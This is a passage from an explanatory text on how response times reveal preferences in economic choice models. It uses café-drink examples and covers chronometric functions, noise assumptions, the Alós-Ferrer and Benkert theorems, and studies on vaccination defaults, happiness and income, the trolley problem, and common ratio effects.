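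Now suppose the customer orders tea over water 88% of the time, so the underlying difference is 2. If r⁻¹(1) is 1, the log-odds of a tea order within one second must be 1, so the customer should order tea within one second on 73% of mornings. If the customer actually does so on 50% of mornings, r⁻¹(1) would have to be 2 for this pair, and no single chronometric function can fit both pairs. Similar checks apply at every other time, and to the less popular drink in each pair. The coffee-tea and tea-water differences must also add up to the coffee-water difference, so the customer should order coffee over water 92% of the time.

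Some data can be ruled out immediately if the noise is unbounded and the function reaches the fastest time at a finite utility difference, because the data must then include a cluster of choices at that time, as the previous section explained. In other cases, finding a permitted combination can be difficult, especially if the shape of the noise is also unknown. The theorem doesn't provide a general procedure for this, as the linear system does for data without noise.

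### Tests on real data

No experiment seems to have tested Echenique and Saito's axioms directly, and their paper contains no data. One obstacle is that the test allows for no error. In the example with four drinks, changing two times by half a second changes whether any function fits. A researcher could use typical times instead of single ones, but would still need a statistical test to decide whether a violation was larger than chance would explain.

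The closest evidence is about the conditions on cycles. Benkert and colleagues report that Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Fehr (2024) used response times to study experiments in which people's majority choices were inconsistent. In a sizable fraction of these cases, the preferences inferred from response times were also inconsistent, so no set of utilities could explain them, whatever the noise. This conclusion assumes that each person's chronometric function is the same for both options. If people choose some options faster for reasons unrelated to utility, we could infer a cycle of preferences where there is none.

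## How are utility differences recovered by inverting the function?

Without noise, an observer who knows the chronometric function can find a utility difference from one choice and its time. The choice gives the sign of the difference, and the inverse function gives its size. If r(v) = 1/v, then r⁻¹(t) = 1/t, so a customer who takes two seconds to choose coffee over tea has a utility difference of 0.5 between them. If the same customer chooses tea over water in half a second, the difference between tea and water is 2. The choices alone would only rank the three drinks, but with the times we can set the utility of water to 0, get 2 for tea and 2.5 for coffee, and predict that choosing coffee over water will take 0.4 seconds.

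Timing errors matter more for fast choices. If each recorded time is 0.1 seconds too long, the inferred utility difference between coffee and tea falls from 0.5 to 0.48, but the one between tea and water falls from 2 to 1.67.

With a rich enough set of options, we wouldn't need to know the function, because Echenique and Saito's theorem fixes the utilities up to scale and origin. But that theorem also assumes there is no noise.

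### A known function with noisy choices

When choices are noisy, inverting the time of an order gives the realised difference, v, on that morning. When the customer took five seconds to order tea, for example, v was −0.2. The underlying difference is the average of v, so we can estimate it by inverting the time of each order, adding a minus sign for tea, and averaging the results over many mornings.

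Summarizing the times before inverting them doesn't recover the utility difference. In the earlier example with two equally good drinks, the median time to order was 0.91 seconds. Inverting that gives a difference of 1.1, although the true difference is zero. The mean time is infinite for this function, so inverting the mean would give a difference of zero for every pair of drinks.

The average of the inverted times is sensitive to very fast responses. If the customer hits the coffee button by accident after 0.01 seconds, the inferred difference is 100. This one slip raises the average over 1,000 mornings by 0.1.

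Benkert and colleagues point out that the inverted times also give the whole distribution of v. Suppose the café also sells cocoa, which has a utility of 1.5, so coffee is better than cocoa by 1 and tea is better than cocoa by 0.5. The noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, as in a probit model. The table shows what an observer would see when the customer chooses between coffee and cocoa, and what the orders imply about v under two possible functions.

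| Order | Share of mornings | Implied v if r(v) = 1/v | Implied v if r(v) = 1/v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee within 0.5 seconds | 15.9% | at least 2 | at least 1.41 |
| Coffee within 1 second | 50.0% | at least 1 | at least 1 |
| Coffee within 2 seconds | 69.1% | at least 0.5 | at least 0.71 |
| Coffee at any time | 84.1% | above 0 | above 0 |
| Cocoa within 2 seconds | 6.7% | at most −0.5 | at most −0.71 |
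| Cocoa within 1 second | 2.3% | at most −1 | at most −1 |

The true function is 1/v, so the third column describes the true distribution. An observer who knew this function could fill in as many rows as the data allowed and would find a normal distribution around 1, without assuming that the noise was normal or even symmetric.

### An unknown function

An observer who wrongly believed that r(v) = 1/v² would get the last column instead, where the size of each difference is the square root of its true size. Both columns show the same drink with the higher utility each morning and rank the mornings in the same order by size of difference, but the ratios between those sizes differ. An order that takes half a second reflects a difference four times as large as one that takes two seconds under the true function, but only twice as large under 1/v².

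This holds for any two decreasing functions. In their main proof, Benkert and colleagues show that if one function is a stretched version of another, the two functions imply distributions of v that are related by the same stretch. So if we don't know the function, we can learn the distribution only up to an unknown stretching of the scale. The stretching leaves zero in place because zero separates orders for one drink from orders for the other.

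Assuming the wrong function can change the sign of the average of v. In an earlier example, tea was ahead by about 1 on nine mornings in ten and coffee was ahead by about 12 on the tenth, so coffee was better by 0.3 on average. If the true function is 1/v, the tea orders take one second and the coffee orders take a twelfth of a second. An observer who assumes 1/v² infers that coffee was ahead by only 3.5 on the mornings it was chosen, and concludes that tea is better by about 0.55 on average.

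How much of the utility scale we can recover also depends on whether the function is the same for both drinks. If it is, a coffee order and a cocoa order that take equally long reflect equally large utility differences in opposite directions. If the customer might order coffee faster than cocoa at the same distance from indifference, the scale can stretch by a different amount on each side of zero. We can then compare the sizes of the utility differences behind coffee orders with each other, but not with those behind cocoa orders.

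Assumptions about the noise can narrow down the function. In the last column of the table, the middle of the distribution is at 1. The highest 15.9% of values start 0.41 above that, while the lowest 15.9% start 1 below it. These distances would be equal if the distribution were symmetric, so someone confident that the noise was symmetric could reject 1/v².

### Comparing two options through a third

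We can sometimes rank two options without knowing the function or seeing anyone choose between them. Suppose there is no noise, and a customer takes longer to choose coffee over tea than to choose coffee over water. From the choices alone, we know only that coffee is better than both. But the slower choice means that tea is closer to coffee in utility than water is, so tea must be better than water. In general, if someone takes longer to choose z over x than to choose z over y, then x is better than y.

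Alós-Ferrer and colleagues credit this argument to Krajbich and colleagues, who reported that response times can predict the strength of preferences. The argument also works with a third option that is worse than the other two. If a customer chooses coffee over cocoa quickly and tea over cocoa slowly, the customer prefers coffee to tea. In both cases the function must be the same for the two pairs, but it can be any decreasing function.

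"Slow" is harder to define when choices are noisy. The customer sometimes orders cocoa instead of coffee, and the coffee orders take anywhere from a fraction of a second to several minutes. We have to summarize these orders in one number that is smaller whenever the utility difference is larger.

### What counts as slow?

Theorem 2 in the 2018 paper by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues provides such a number for symmetric noise. It is the critical time from the previous section. If p(x, z) is the probability of choosing x over z, and is above one half, the critical time t* satisfies

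F(t*) = p(z, x) / p(x, z)

where F(t) is the share of x choices made by time t. This time equals r(2d), where d is the underlying difference between x and z, because with symmetric noise v is above 2d as often as it is below zero.

In the probit example, the difference between coffee and cocoa is 1. The customer orders coffee on 84.1% of mornings and cocoa on 15.9%, so the percentile is 0.159/0.841 = 0.189. The fastest 18.9% of coffee orders take at most r(2), which is half a second.

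The utility difference between tea and cocoa is 0.5. The customer orders tea on 69.1% of mornings and cocoa on 30.9%, so the percentile is 0.446. The fastest 44.6% of tea orders take at most one second, which is r(1).

Coffee has the shorter critical time, so it is further above cocoa in utility than tea is and must be better than tea. An observer can calculate both times from the data without knowing that r(v) = 1/v or that the noise is normal. Because the noise is symmetric, the observer can also predict that the customer will choose coffee more often than tea when offered the two. If the critical times had been equal, the observer would have predicted an even split.

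If the third option, z, is better than the other two, the comparison is reversed, and a longer critical time for choosing z over x means that x is closer to z and therefore better. If z is better than one option and worse than the other, we can rank the two from the choice frequencies alone.

We can combine these rankings with ordinary majority choices. If response times show that the customer prefers coffee to tea, and they usually choose tea over water, then they also prefer coffee to water.

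### Why the mean and median don't work

The theorem allows the amount of noise to differ between pairs. Noisier utilities produce large realised differences more often, and people choose faster when the realised difference is large. So people may choose quickly from a pair because the underlying difference is large or because there is a lot of noise.

The table compares coffee over cocoa with tea over cocoa, at two other noise levels in the second pair. As before, r(v) = 1/v and the noise is normal.

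| Choice | Underlying difference | Standard deviation of noise | How often the customer makes it | Median time | Critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee over cocoa | 1 | 1 | 84% | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Tea over cocoa, very noisy | 0.5 | 3 | 57% | 0.45 | 1 |
| Tea over cocoa, hardly noisy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 98% | 1.97 | 1 |

In the very noisy case, the median tea order is faster than the median coffee order, so an observer using medians would wrongly conclude that tea is better than coffee. In the last row, an observer using choice frequencies would make the same mistake, because the customer chooses tea over cocoa more reliably than coffee over cocoa. The critical time for tea is one second in both cases because it depends only on the underlying difference in utility.

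Any other fixed percentile would have the same problem as the median. The critical time avoids this problem because it falls at a different percentile for each pair, the 77th in the very noisy case and the 2nd in the last one.

The mean has a further problem when r is unknown. Suppose one set of orders always takes 2 seconds, and in another set half take 1 second and half take 2.9. The second set has the lower mean, 1.95 seconds. If we square all the times, the means become 4 and about 4.7, so the ranking reverses. Squaring the times amounts to using a different decreasing function, and a method that works for every such function must give the same ranking either way. Rankings by percentile don't change, because squaring keeps the times in the same order.

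### Where averages do work

Average times are useful if we assume a particular model of the decision. Echenique and colleagues score each choice as 1 for the first option and −1 for the second, then estimate preferences from the average choice divided by the average time.

In the drift-diffusion model with fixed boundaries, the mean time is B/μ times the average score, so the ratio of average score to mean time is μ/B. In the earlier example, with a drift μ of 0.5 and a boundary B of 1, the average score is 0.46 and the mean time is 0.92 seconds, so the ratio is 0.5, which is the underlying utility difference.

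To estimate something like a person's impatience from many different pairs, the method searches for the value that minimizes the average of

tg²/2 − sg

where t is the time of a choice, s is its score, and g is the ratio that the candidate value predicts for that pair. For a single pair, this expression is smallest when g equals the average score divided by the average time.

Unlike Theorem 2, which only ranks utility differences, the method gives their sizes, but it needs a model in which the ratio has a known form. In a chronometric model with r(v) = 1/v, the mean time is infinite, so the ratio is useless. With r(v) = 1/√v and logit noise, the mean times given earlier give ratios of 0.38 for a difference of 1 and 0.81 for a difference of 2. The second ratio should be exactly twice the first, so the method would be only slightly off here.

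### Ranking many options

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani use a slightly different percentile, 1/(2p), where p is the probability of choosing the more popular option. If the customer orders coffee on a share p of all mornings, including those on which they order cocoa, then a share 1/(2p) of the coffee orders is half of all mornings. The time at this percentile, which we can call the halfway time, is therefore the time by which the customer has ordered coffee on half of all mornings.

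With symmetric noise, v is above the underlying difference d on half of all mornings, so the halfway time equals r(d). The halfway time is one second for coffee over cocoa and two seconds for tea over cocoa. Like the critical time, it is shorter for larger differences, so both times rank the differences in the same order.

The halfway time is easier to estimate from a small number of choices. Suppose the customer chooses between coffee and cocoa 12 times:

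- If they order coffee ten times and cocoa twice, the critical time is that of the second-fastest coffee order. With 11 coffee orders and one cocoa order, it is that of the fastest, and with no cocoa orders it doesn't exist.
- The halfway time is that of the sixth-fastest coffee order in all these cases.

In practice, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani don't count orders but estimate a smooth distribution from the logarithms of the times.

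To rank many options, a researcher can compare each with the same reference option. Suppose the reference is cocoa and the other options are coffee, tea, milk and water.

| Choice the customer usually makes | Halfway time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Coffee over cocoa | 1 |
| Tea over cocoa | 2 |
| Cocoa over milk | 4 |
| Cocoa over water | 0.67 |

Coffee and tea rank above cocoa, and coffee ranks above tea because its halfway time is shorter. Milk and water rank below cocoa, and milk ranks above water because the customer takes longer to reject it. The full ranking is coffee, tea, cocoa, milk, water. Finding it takes four pairs instead of the ten that five drinks can form. With 20 options it would take 19 pairs instead of 190, although the customer would have to choose from each pair several times.

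Halfway and critical times together can also show how large one difference is relative to another. The halfway time for coffee over cocoa, which is r at coffee's lead over cocoa, is one second. The critical time for tea over cocoa, which is r at twice tea's lead, is also one second. Since r is decreasing, equal times mean equal differences, so coffee's lead must be exactly twice tea's. If coffee's halfway time had been shorter than tea's critical time, we would know only that coffee's lead was more than twice tea's.

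### Predicting how often people will choose an option

Theorem 2 predicts which of two options a person will choose more often, but not how often. To predict how often, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also assume that the noise is Fechnerian, which means the distribution of v has the same shape for every pair of options and only its centre differs.

Even under this assumption, choice frequencies alone would not be enough, because the prediction depends on the shape of the noise. The customer chooses coffee over cocoa 84.1% of the time and tea over cocoa 69.1% of the time. The predicted frequency of choosing coffee over tea is then 69% with normal noise, 70% with logistic noise, and 74% with double exponential noise, which has a sharp peak and thicker tails.

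Theorem 3 uses response times instead of an assumed shape. When x and y are both better than z, and x is the best of the three, the predicted probability of choosing x over y is

p(x, y) = p(x, z) · F(θ)

where F is the distribution of times for choosing x over z, and θ is the halfway time for choosing y over z. In the example, this takes two steps:

1. Find the time by which the customer has chosen tea over cocoa on half of all mornings. This is two seconds.
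2. Find how often the customer chooses coffee over cocoa within that time. They do so on 69.1% of mornings, which is 84.1% of mornings in total multiplied by the 82.2% of coffee orders that take at most two seconds.

The prediction is therefore that the customer will choose coffee over tea 69.1% of the time. This is correct, because the underlying difference between them is 0.5, and a normal variable with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 is positive with probability 0.691. (It is the same as the probability of choosing tea over cocoa only because tea happens to be halfway between the other two.)

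The first step finds r(0.5), the time that corresponds to tea's lead over cocoa. The second step finds how often coffee's realised lead over cocoa exceeds tea's underlying lead. Subtracting tea's underlying lead from coffee's realised lead gives a variable centred on the utility difference between coffee and tea. Under the Fechnerian assumption, this variable has the same distribution as the realised difference when the customer chooses between coffee and tea. So coffee's realised lead exceeds tea's underlying lead exactly as often as the customer would choose coffee over tea.

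We use the function r only to match a time in one pair with the same time in another, so its shape cancels out. We therefore don't have to work out that, for example, two seconds corresponds to a difference of 0.5.

A similar formula applies when the reference is better than the less attractive of the two options. Suppose we use coffee as the reference to predict the choice between tea and cocoa. The customer chooses coffee over cocoa within one second on half of all mornings, and coffee over tea within one second on 30.9% of mornings. The predicted probability of choosing tea over cocoa is therefore 100% − 30.9% = 69.1%, which is also correct. If the less attractive option is as good as the reference, the prediction requires no response times, because the customer will choose the more attractive option equally often over either.

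We can also check the assumptions by making the same prediction another way. With cocoa as the reference again, coffee's halfway time is one second. The customer chooses tea over cocoa within one second on 30.9% of mornings, and under the Fechnerian assumption this should equal the probability of choosing tea over coffee. It agrees with the 69.1% predicted for coffee, since the two probabilities sum to 100%. If the two calculations disagreed by more than chance would explain, either the noise is not Fechnerian or the two pairs do not share a chronometric function.

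This check uses only the two pairs with cocoa, so it can't detect a problem specific to the pair we want to predict. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both of those pairs but 3 when the customer chooses between coffee and tea, perhaps because that choice depends on how well they slept. The prediction would still be 69%, but the customer would choose coffee only 57% of the time. Theorem 2 would still correctly predict that the customer chooses coffee more often than tea, since it requires only symmetric noise. In tests on choices between gambles, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani likewise found that response times gave a clearer advantage in predicting which option people would choose than in predicting how often they would choose it.

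## What can be inferred when neither the function nor the noise is known?

The predictions in the previous section work with any chronometric function, but they require symmetric or Fechnerian noise. Suppose we drop symmetry too, and assume only that the noise averages to zero and that one decreasing function r gives the response time for both options. This is sometimes still enough to tell which option a person prefers.

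Data reveal a preference for coffee over tea only if coffee has the higher underlying utility in every model that rationalises the data. If tea has the higher utility in even one of those models, the data do not reveal a preference for coffee.

### Choice frequencies alone

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that choice frequencies never meet this standard when the noise is unrestricted, because for any frequencies and any utilities, some noise distribution makes the two consistent.

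Suppose the customer orders coffee on 60% of mornings. Both models in the table predict this. In each, the lead of the chosen drink is spread evenly over a range.

| Coffee's lead when chosen | Tea's lead when chosen | Underlying difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.33 | 0 to 1 | 0.6 × 1.17 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 4 | 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.5 |

Coffee is better in the first model and tea in the second. The frequencies show how often each drink is ahead but not by how much. Observing more mornings doesn't help, and even a nine-to-one majority can mislead, as in the earlier example with tea.

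Logit and probit models assume symmetric noise, which rules such cases out, so they can treat the majority choice as the preferred one. But an analyst who sees only how often people choose each option in a pair can't check whether the noise is symmetric. Assumptions about noise have changed researchers' conclusions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite Buschena and Zilberman (2000), who found evidence in one dataset for alternatives to expected utility theory when they assumed that the noise had the same variance in every choice, but not when they allowed the variance to differ.

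### When the less popular option is better

Noise can be asymmetric even in simple choices. In an example by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a person chooses between $1 for sure and a lottery that pays $20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing. The lottery also pays $1 on average. The utility of m dollars is m^α, and α is drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 on each occasion. The person dislikes risk when α is below 1 and likes it when α is above 1.

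The sure dollar always has a utility of 1, and the lottery has a utility of 20^α/20.

| α | Utility of the lottery | Lottery's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.17 | −0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | −0.59 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.82 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 | 3.31 | 2.31 |

The person takes the sure dollar whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. When they do, its utility is higher than the lottery's by 0.54 on average, and never by more than 0.83. When they take the lottery, its utility is higher by 0.93 on average. On average over all choices, the lottery's utility is therefore higher by 0.4 × 0.93 − 0.6 × 0.54, or about 0.05. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude from the 60% that the sure dollar was better.

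The result depends on comparing utilities between occasions when the person feels differently about risk. If we measured money in units of $20 instead of $1, the same formula would give the same choices but put the sure dollar ahead by about 0.05. We can't determine from choices alone which scale is right. In a chronometric model, response times can help, because equal times must correspond to equal utility differences.

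### A test that works for any noise

Theorem 1 of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues states that the data reveal a preference for x over y if, by every time t, the person has chosen x at least as often as y. In symbols, the condition is

p(x, y) · F(x, y)(t) ≥ p(y, x) · F(y, x)(t) for every t

where p(x, y) is the probability of choosing x and F(x, y)(t) is the share of x choices made by time t. The preference is strict if x is strictly ahead at some time.

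To see why this works, suppose the customer ordered coffee after 1, 3 and 4 seconds, and tea after 2 and 5 seconds. If we count the orders from fastest to slowest, coffee is never behind, so we can pair each tea order with a faster coffee order: the 2-second tea with the 1-second coffee, and the 5-second tea with the 3-second coffee. A faster order means a larger lead, so coffee's lead was larger than tea's in both pairs, and the unmatched 4-second order is another lead for coffee. Coffee is therefore ahead on average over these five mornings, whatever r is.

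The general proof has three steps:

1. The customer orders coffee within t seconds when v is at least r⁻¹(t), and tea within t seconds when v is at most −r⁻¹(t).
2. If coffee is never behind, then for every size a, v is at least a at least as often as it is at most −a. We don't need to know which time belongs to which size, because the comparison holds for all of them.
3. The mean of v is the area under the curve P(v ≥ a) minus the area under the curve P(v ≤ −a), with a running from zero to infinity. Since the first curve is never below the second, the mean can't be negative.

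For the test to show that the customer prefers coffee, they must order it at least as often as tea over all mornings. The test can therefore confirm a preference for the drink ordered more often or be inconclusive, but it can't show a preference for the drink ordered less often. If the customer orders each drink half the time, tea orders must be slower, with a smaller share of them finished at any moment. If the customer orders coffee 75% of the time, tea orders can be somewhat faster, because the share of them finished by any time can be up to three times the share of coffee orders.

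The choices can also come from many people who each choose once. A revealed preference for coffee then means that the population's average utility is higher for coffee than for tea. This interpretation requires a given response time to indicate the same strength of preference in different people, at least on average.

### The lottery example again

If r(v) = 1/v, the choices between the lottery and the sure dollar build up as follows.

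| Time t | Lottery chosen by t | Sure dollar chosen by t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 26% | 37% |
| 5 | 34% | 53% |
| Any | 40% | 60% |

The sure dollar is never ahead by more than 0.83, so choosing it takes at least 1.2 seconds. By then the person has chosen the lottery on about 20% of all occasions. The lottery leads early and the sure dollar leads later, so neither passes the test. The 20% doesn't depend on r, because it is the share of occasions on which the lottery is ahead by more than 0.83.

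The test avoids the analyst's mistake of assuming symmetry, but it doesn't give the right answer either. No method could find it from these data without further assumptions, because if the true function were 1/v² instead of 1/v, the same choices and times would mean that the sure dollar was better by about 0.07.

### Which models always pass

With symmetric noise, the better option always passes the test. If coffee is better by d, the distribution of v is symmetric around d, so v is at least a exactly as often as it is at most 2d − a. Since 2d − a is greater than −a, v is at most −a no more often than it is at least a. This covers logit and probit models, including versions in which some pairs are noisier than others.

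Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the drift-diffusion model passes too, whether its boundaries are fixed or narrowing. At every moment, the customer is more likely to choose the better drink, even if narrowing boundaries reduce its advantage over time. The better option still passes if response times contain the second, independent source of noise mentioned earlier, as long as the noise in utility is symmetric and can take any value.

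An analyst who believes in logit loses nothing by using the test, at least with unlimited data, because it would find the same preferences if logit is correct and may prevent an error otherwise. If neither option passes in a very large sample, we can rule out every symmetric model in which both options have the same chronometric function.

According to Benkert and colleagues, the test gives an answer for slightly more than 60% of the stochastic choices in data published by Clithero in 2018. The rest may involve asymmetric noise or reflect small samples. If orders for the two drinks take equally long and the customer has ordered coffee six times and tea four times, the chance that coffee was never behind is only 43%.

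Small samples can also produce false positives. If a customer is indifferent between the two drinks and equally fast in choosing either, there is a 45% chance that one of them never falls behind over 11 orders. The theorem is about true distributions, so a researcher who applies it to a few repetitions still needs a statistical test.

The test also depends on r being the same for both options. Suppose the tea button is harder to reach and adds half a second. A tea order after 1.5 seconds then indicates as large a utility difference as a coffee order after one second, so we should compare the coffee orders made by each time with the tea orders made by half a second later. Benkert and colleagues suggest trying several such adjustments if the size of the asymmetry is unknown. If coffee stays ahead under all of them, the conclusion doesn't depend on which adjustment is right.

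### The general rule

Whether v is positive on average can depend on how we stretch the utility scale, as the lottery example showed. Theorem 1 avoids this problem by using a different condition, that v ≥ a at least as often as v ≤ −a, for every a. If this condition holds, it still holds after we stretch both sides of zero equally, and it implies that the mean isn't negative.

Benkert and colleagues generalize the idea. An analyst can detect a property of the distribution of v if the property survives every transformation of the scale that the analyst can't rule out. The procedure is:

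1. Convert the choices and times into a distribution of v, as before, using any admissible chronometric function as a reference.
2. Check whether this distribution has the property.
3. Check whether the property survives every stretching of the scale that could turn the reference into another admissible function.

The theorem works because, as the previous section explained, the distributions implied by two different functions differ only by a stretching of the scale. If a property holds under the reference function and every admissible stretching preserves it, it must also hold under the true function. We can detect a property's absence in the same way if every admissible stretching preserves that absence. Failing to detect a property shows only that some model consistent with the data lacks it.

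Many uses of the theorem compare groups of people who answer the same question. Suppose a survey asks people whether they are happy, and let v be a person's happiness, measured from the point at which the answer switches from "unhappy" to "happy". The table shows which assumptions about the function are enough to detect some common properties.

| Property | Same function for both answers? | Same function for all groups? |
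|---|---|---|
| The average is positive, by the condition in Theorem 1 | Yes | Not applicable |
| One group is happier at every level | No | Yes |
| One group has fewer people at both extremes | No | Yes |
| The rank correlation between happiness and income has a given value | No | Yes |
| One group is happier on average, by a condition like Theorem 1's | Yes | Yes |
| One group will respond more to a treatment | No | Yes, for the answer that people may abandon |

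Group A is "happier at every level" than group B if, for any level of happiness, the share of people above it is at least as large in A as in B. In the data, by every time t, the share of people who have answered "happy" must be at least as large in A as in B, and the share who have answered "unhappy" must be no larger. We compare happy answers only with happy answers, so the comparison still works if people generally give them faster than unhappy ones. But it can be misleading if one group answers faster than the other for reasons unrelated to happiness.

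Inferring other properties requires knowing much more about the function. The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, stays the same if we double everyone's happiness but not if we stretch the top of the scale more than the bottom. We can calculate it only if we know r up to a change of units. An analyst who doesn't know r that precisely can repeat the calculation for several plausible functions and report the range of results.

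### What people prefer behind a default

People often go along with whichever option is the default. If many employees stay in a pension plan because leaving requires filling in a form, their choices don't show how many of them want the plan. Benkert and colleagues tested whether response times can fill this gap, using an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech (2023) on COVID-19 vaccination. About 600 people said whether they intended to get vaccinated. Each saw one of three versions of the question at random:

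- Opt-in. There was no appointment, and staying unvaccinated was the preset answer.
- Opt-out. There was already an appointment, and getting the vaccine was the preset answer.
- Active choice. There was no preset answer.

The task was to predict the share who would decline under active choice using only the answers under the two defaults. The method assumes that the default pushes a truly indifferent person towards the default option by the same amount in either version, without changing how many people lie on either side of that person. It also assumes that the function r for people who choose the default is the same in both versions. Choosing the default can be quicker than choosing the alternative, for example because it takes fewer clicks.

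Imagine someone who is truly indifferent. They decline under opt-in and accept under opt-out, and by assumption both take the same time, t*. Under opt-in, the people who truly prefer to decline do so before t*. Under opt-out, the people who truly prefer the vaccine accept before t*, so those who prefer to decline are everyone else. The two counts have to agree:

share who declined by t* under opt-in = share who had not accepted by t* under opt-out

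The researchers first adjusted the response times for how fast each person was in general. As t increases, the left side rises from zero to 34.2% and the right side falls from 100% to 30.3%. The prediction is the value where they meet, which lies between 30.3% and 34.2%.

They compared the result with two other methods. One averages the two shares. The other, by Goldin and Reck, assumes that some people always follow the default and the rest always follow their preferences, so anyone who chooses against a default must belong to the second group. 30.3% declined despite opt-out and 65.8% accepted despite opt-in, so the predicted share declining is 30.3/(30.3 + 65.8).

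| | Share declining the vaccine |
|---|---|
| Observed under opt-in | 0.342 |
| Observed under opt-out | 0.303 |
| Observed under active choice | 0.335 |
| Predicted from response times | 0.338 |
| Predicted by averaging | 0.323 |
| Predicted by Goldin and Reck's method | 0.315 |

The prediction from response times was the closest. The two defaults differ by 3.9 percentage points, and the active-choice share implies that about 82% of the people who make up this difference would rather decline, so opt-in suits more of the people who follow the default. Response times also favour opt-in, while Goldin and Reck's method favours opt-out and averaging always produces a tie.

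To see how much luck was involved, Benkert and colleagues resampled the opt-in and opt-out groups 5,000 times with replacement. Predictions based on response times were closest in 56.7% of samples, those from Goldin and Reck's method in 22.5% and those from averaging in 20.8%. In 2,743 of the samples, the active-choice share lay between the shares under the two defaults, so one default was clearly better. Using response times identified the better default in 65.8% of these samples and Goldin and Reck's method did so in 33.8%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

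This is encouraging but not strong evidence. With roughly 200 people per version, the active-choice share has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is almost as large as the difference between the defaults. The prediction from response times was off by less than one person's answer, and the other two predictions were off by about two and four answers. Drawing new samples doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the researchers kept the active-choice share fixed at 0.335. If it had been 0.32, averaging would have come closest in the original data.

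### Income and happiness

In surveys, the share of people who say they are happy tends to rise with income, but by less and less. This doesn't prove that extra income adds less happiness for the rich. If a few rich people were extremely happy, average happiness among the rich could be far higher even though the share who said they were happy barely rose.

Benkert and colleagues tested this with data from Liu and Netzer's online survey, in which 3,743 people said whether they were "rather happy" or "rather unhappy". The survey recorded three income bands, with midpoints of about $20,000, $55,000 and $90,000. An equal mixture of the low and high bands has the same average income as the middle band. So if each extra dollar adds less happiness than the last, the middle band should be happier on average than the mixture.

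This holds if, for every time t, the middle band's lead over the mixture in happy answers given by t is at least as large as its lead in unhappy answers given by t. A few extremely happy rich people would violate this condition, because they would answer "happy" very fast and put the mixture ahead in happy answers at short times.

The data violated the condition slightly at some short times, but by no more than chance would explain (p = 0.955). Changing the weights in the mixture made little difference. The reverse condition, which would establish that extra income adds more and more happiness, failed clearly (p < 0.001).

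The results fit the usual view that the benefits of extra income diminish as income rises, but they don't establish it. The condition for diminishing benefits was not rejected, which is weaker than confirming it. The reverse condition is sufficient but not necessary for increasing benefits, so rejecting it doesn't rule them out. The comparison also uses only three income bands and doesn't control for other differences between them.

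Liu and Netzer had already used the survey to check whether some groups were happier than others at every level, which standard models of happiness data often assume. They often found no reason in the response times to reject this assumption, especially where a standard model had found a significant difference. The response times were compatible with the middle band being happier than the low band at every level, but not with the high band being happier than the middle band at every level.

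### Predicting who will change their mind

People who are close to indifferent are easier to sway, so a treatment that favours an option should change more minds in a group where more people reject the option slowly. This prediction requires that, for every time t, the share of the group that says no and takes longer than t is at least as large as in the comparison group. Checking this takes only answers and response times from before the treatment.

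Benkert and colleagues tried this on answers to the trolley problem, which Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson collected from 1,200 people. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to save them causes one other death. When saving them meant pushing a man off a bridge, 43.3% found it morally admissible, compared with 83.6% when it meant pulling a lever to divert the trolley. The lever version counts as the treatment.

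The researchers split the participants in nine ways, including by gender, age, politics and attentiveness. They used answers to the bridge version to predict which half of each split would shift more. Eight splits gave a prediction at the 5% significance level, and all eight predictions were correct. For example, women shifted more than men, and attentive people shifted more than inattentive ones. The ninth split, by income, gave no prediction.

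Part of this success may not depend on response times. Where more people object to pushing the man, more people can change their minds, and the condition already requires that group to have at least as many objectors. The nine splits also use the same participants, so the eight correct predictions aren't independent.

### Preferences that go in circles

Theorem 1 applies to one pair of options at a time, so it doesn't require utility differences to add up across pairs. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) extend it to models that replace u(x) − u(y) with a general strength of preference, which can favour a over b, b over c and c over a. They used this extension to show that noise can't explain some of the inconsistent majority choices described earlier.

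Earlier studies had often found such cycles in majority choices, but critics could always attribute them to noise. Response times provide a rough check. Noise mostly reverses close choices, which tend to be slow, so a cycle caused by noise should usually contain at least one slow choice. The paper reanalyzes two experiments in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries. In one, the average participant's majority choices formed about 20 of 95 possible cycles, and 54% of the cycles formed contained only fast choices. In the other, they formed 47 of 306 possible cycles, and 90% of those formed contained only fast choices.

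The paper then applies the extended theorem to every choice in each cycle. In the cycles it confirms, people typically accept, several times in a row, a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning. They then accept a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which returns them to the option they started with.

### The common ratio effect

A similar dispute concerns the common ratio effect. Many people choose 16 Swiss francs for sure over an 80% chance of 21 francs, but many also choose a 20% chance of 21 francs over a 25% chance of 16. The second pair of options has the same prizes as the first, with both probabilities divided by four, so under expected utility theory people should make the same choice in both.

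Noise could produce this pattern even if everyone preferred the safer option in both pairs. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the utility difference by four, so people make more mistakes in the second pair. McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 people for valuations instead of choices (*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, 2024). They found no evidence of systematic preferences that would produce the pattern without noise.

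Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues used response times to reach the opposite conclusion in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*. In their experiment, 115 students chose from 18 pairs of lotteries, 11 times each. The condition in Theorem 1 revealed a preference in almost 90% of cases, and preferences often reversed between the two types of pair. Because the test leaves some cases open, it gives only a lower bound on how common these reversals are.

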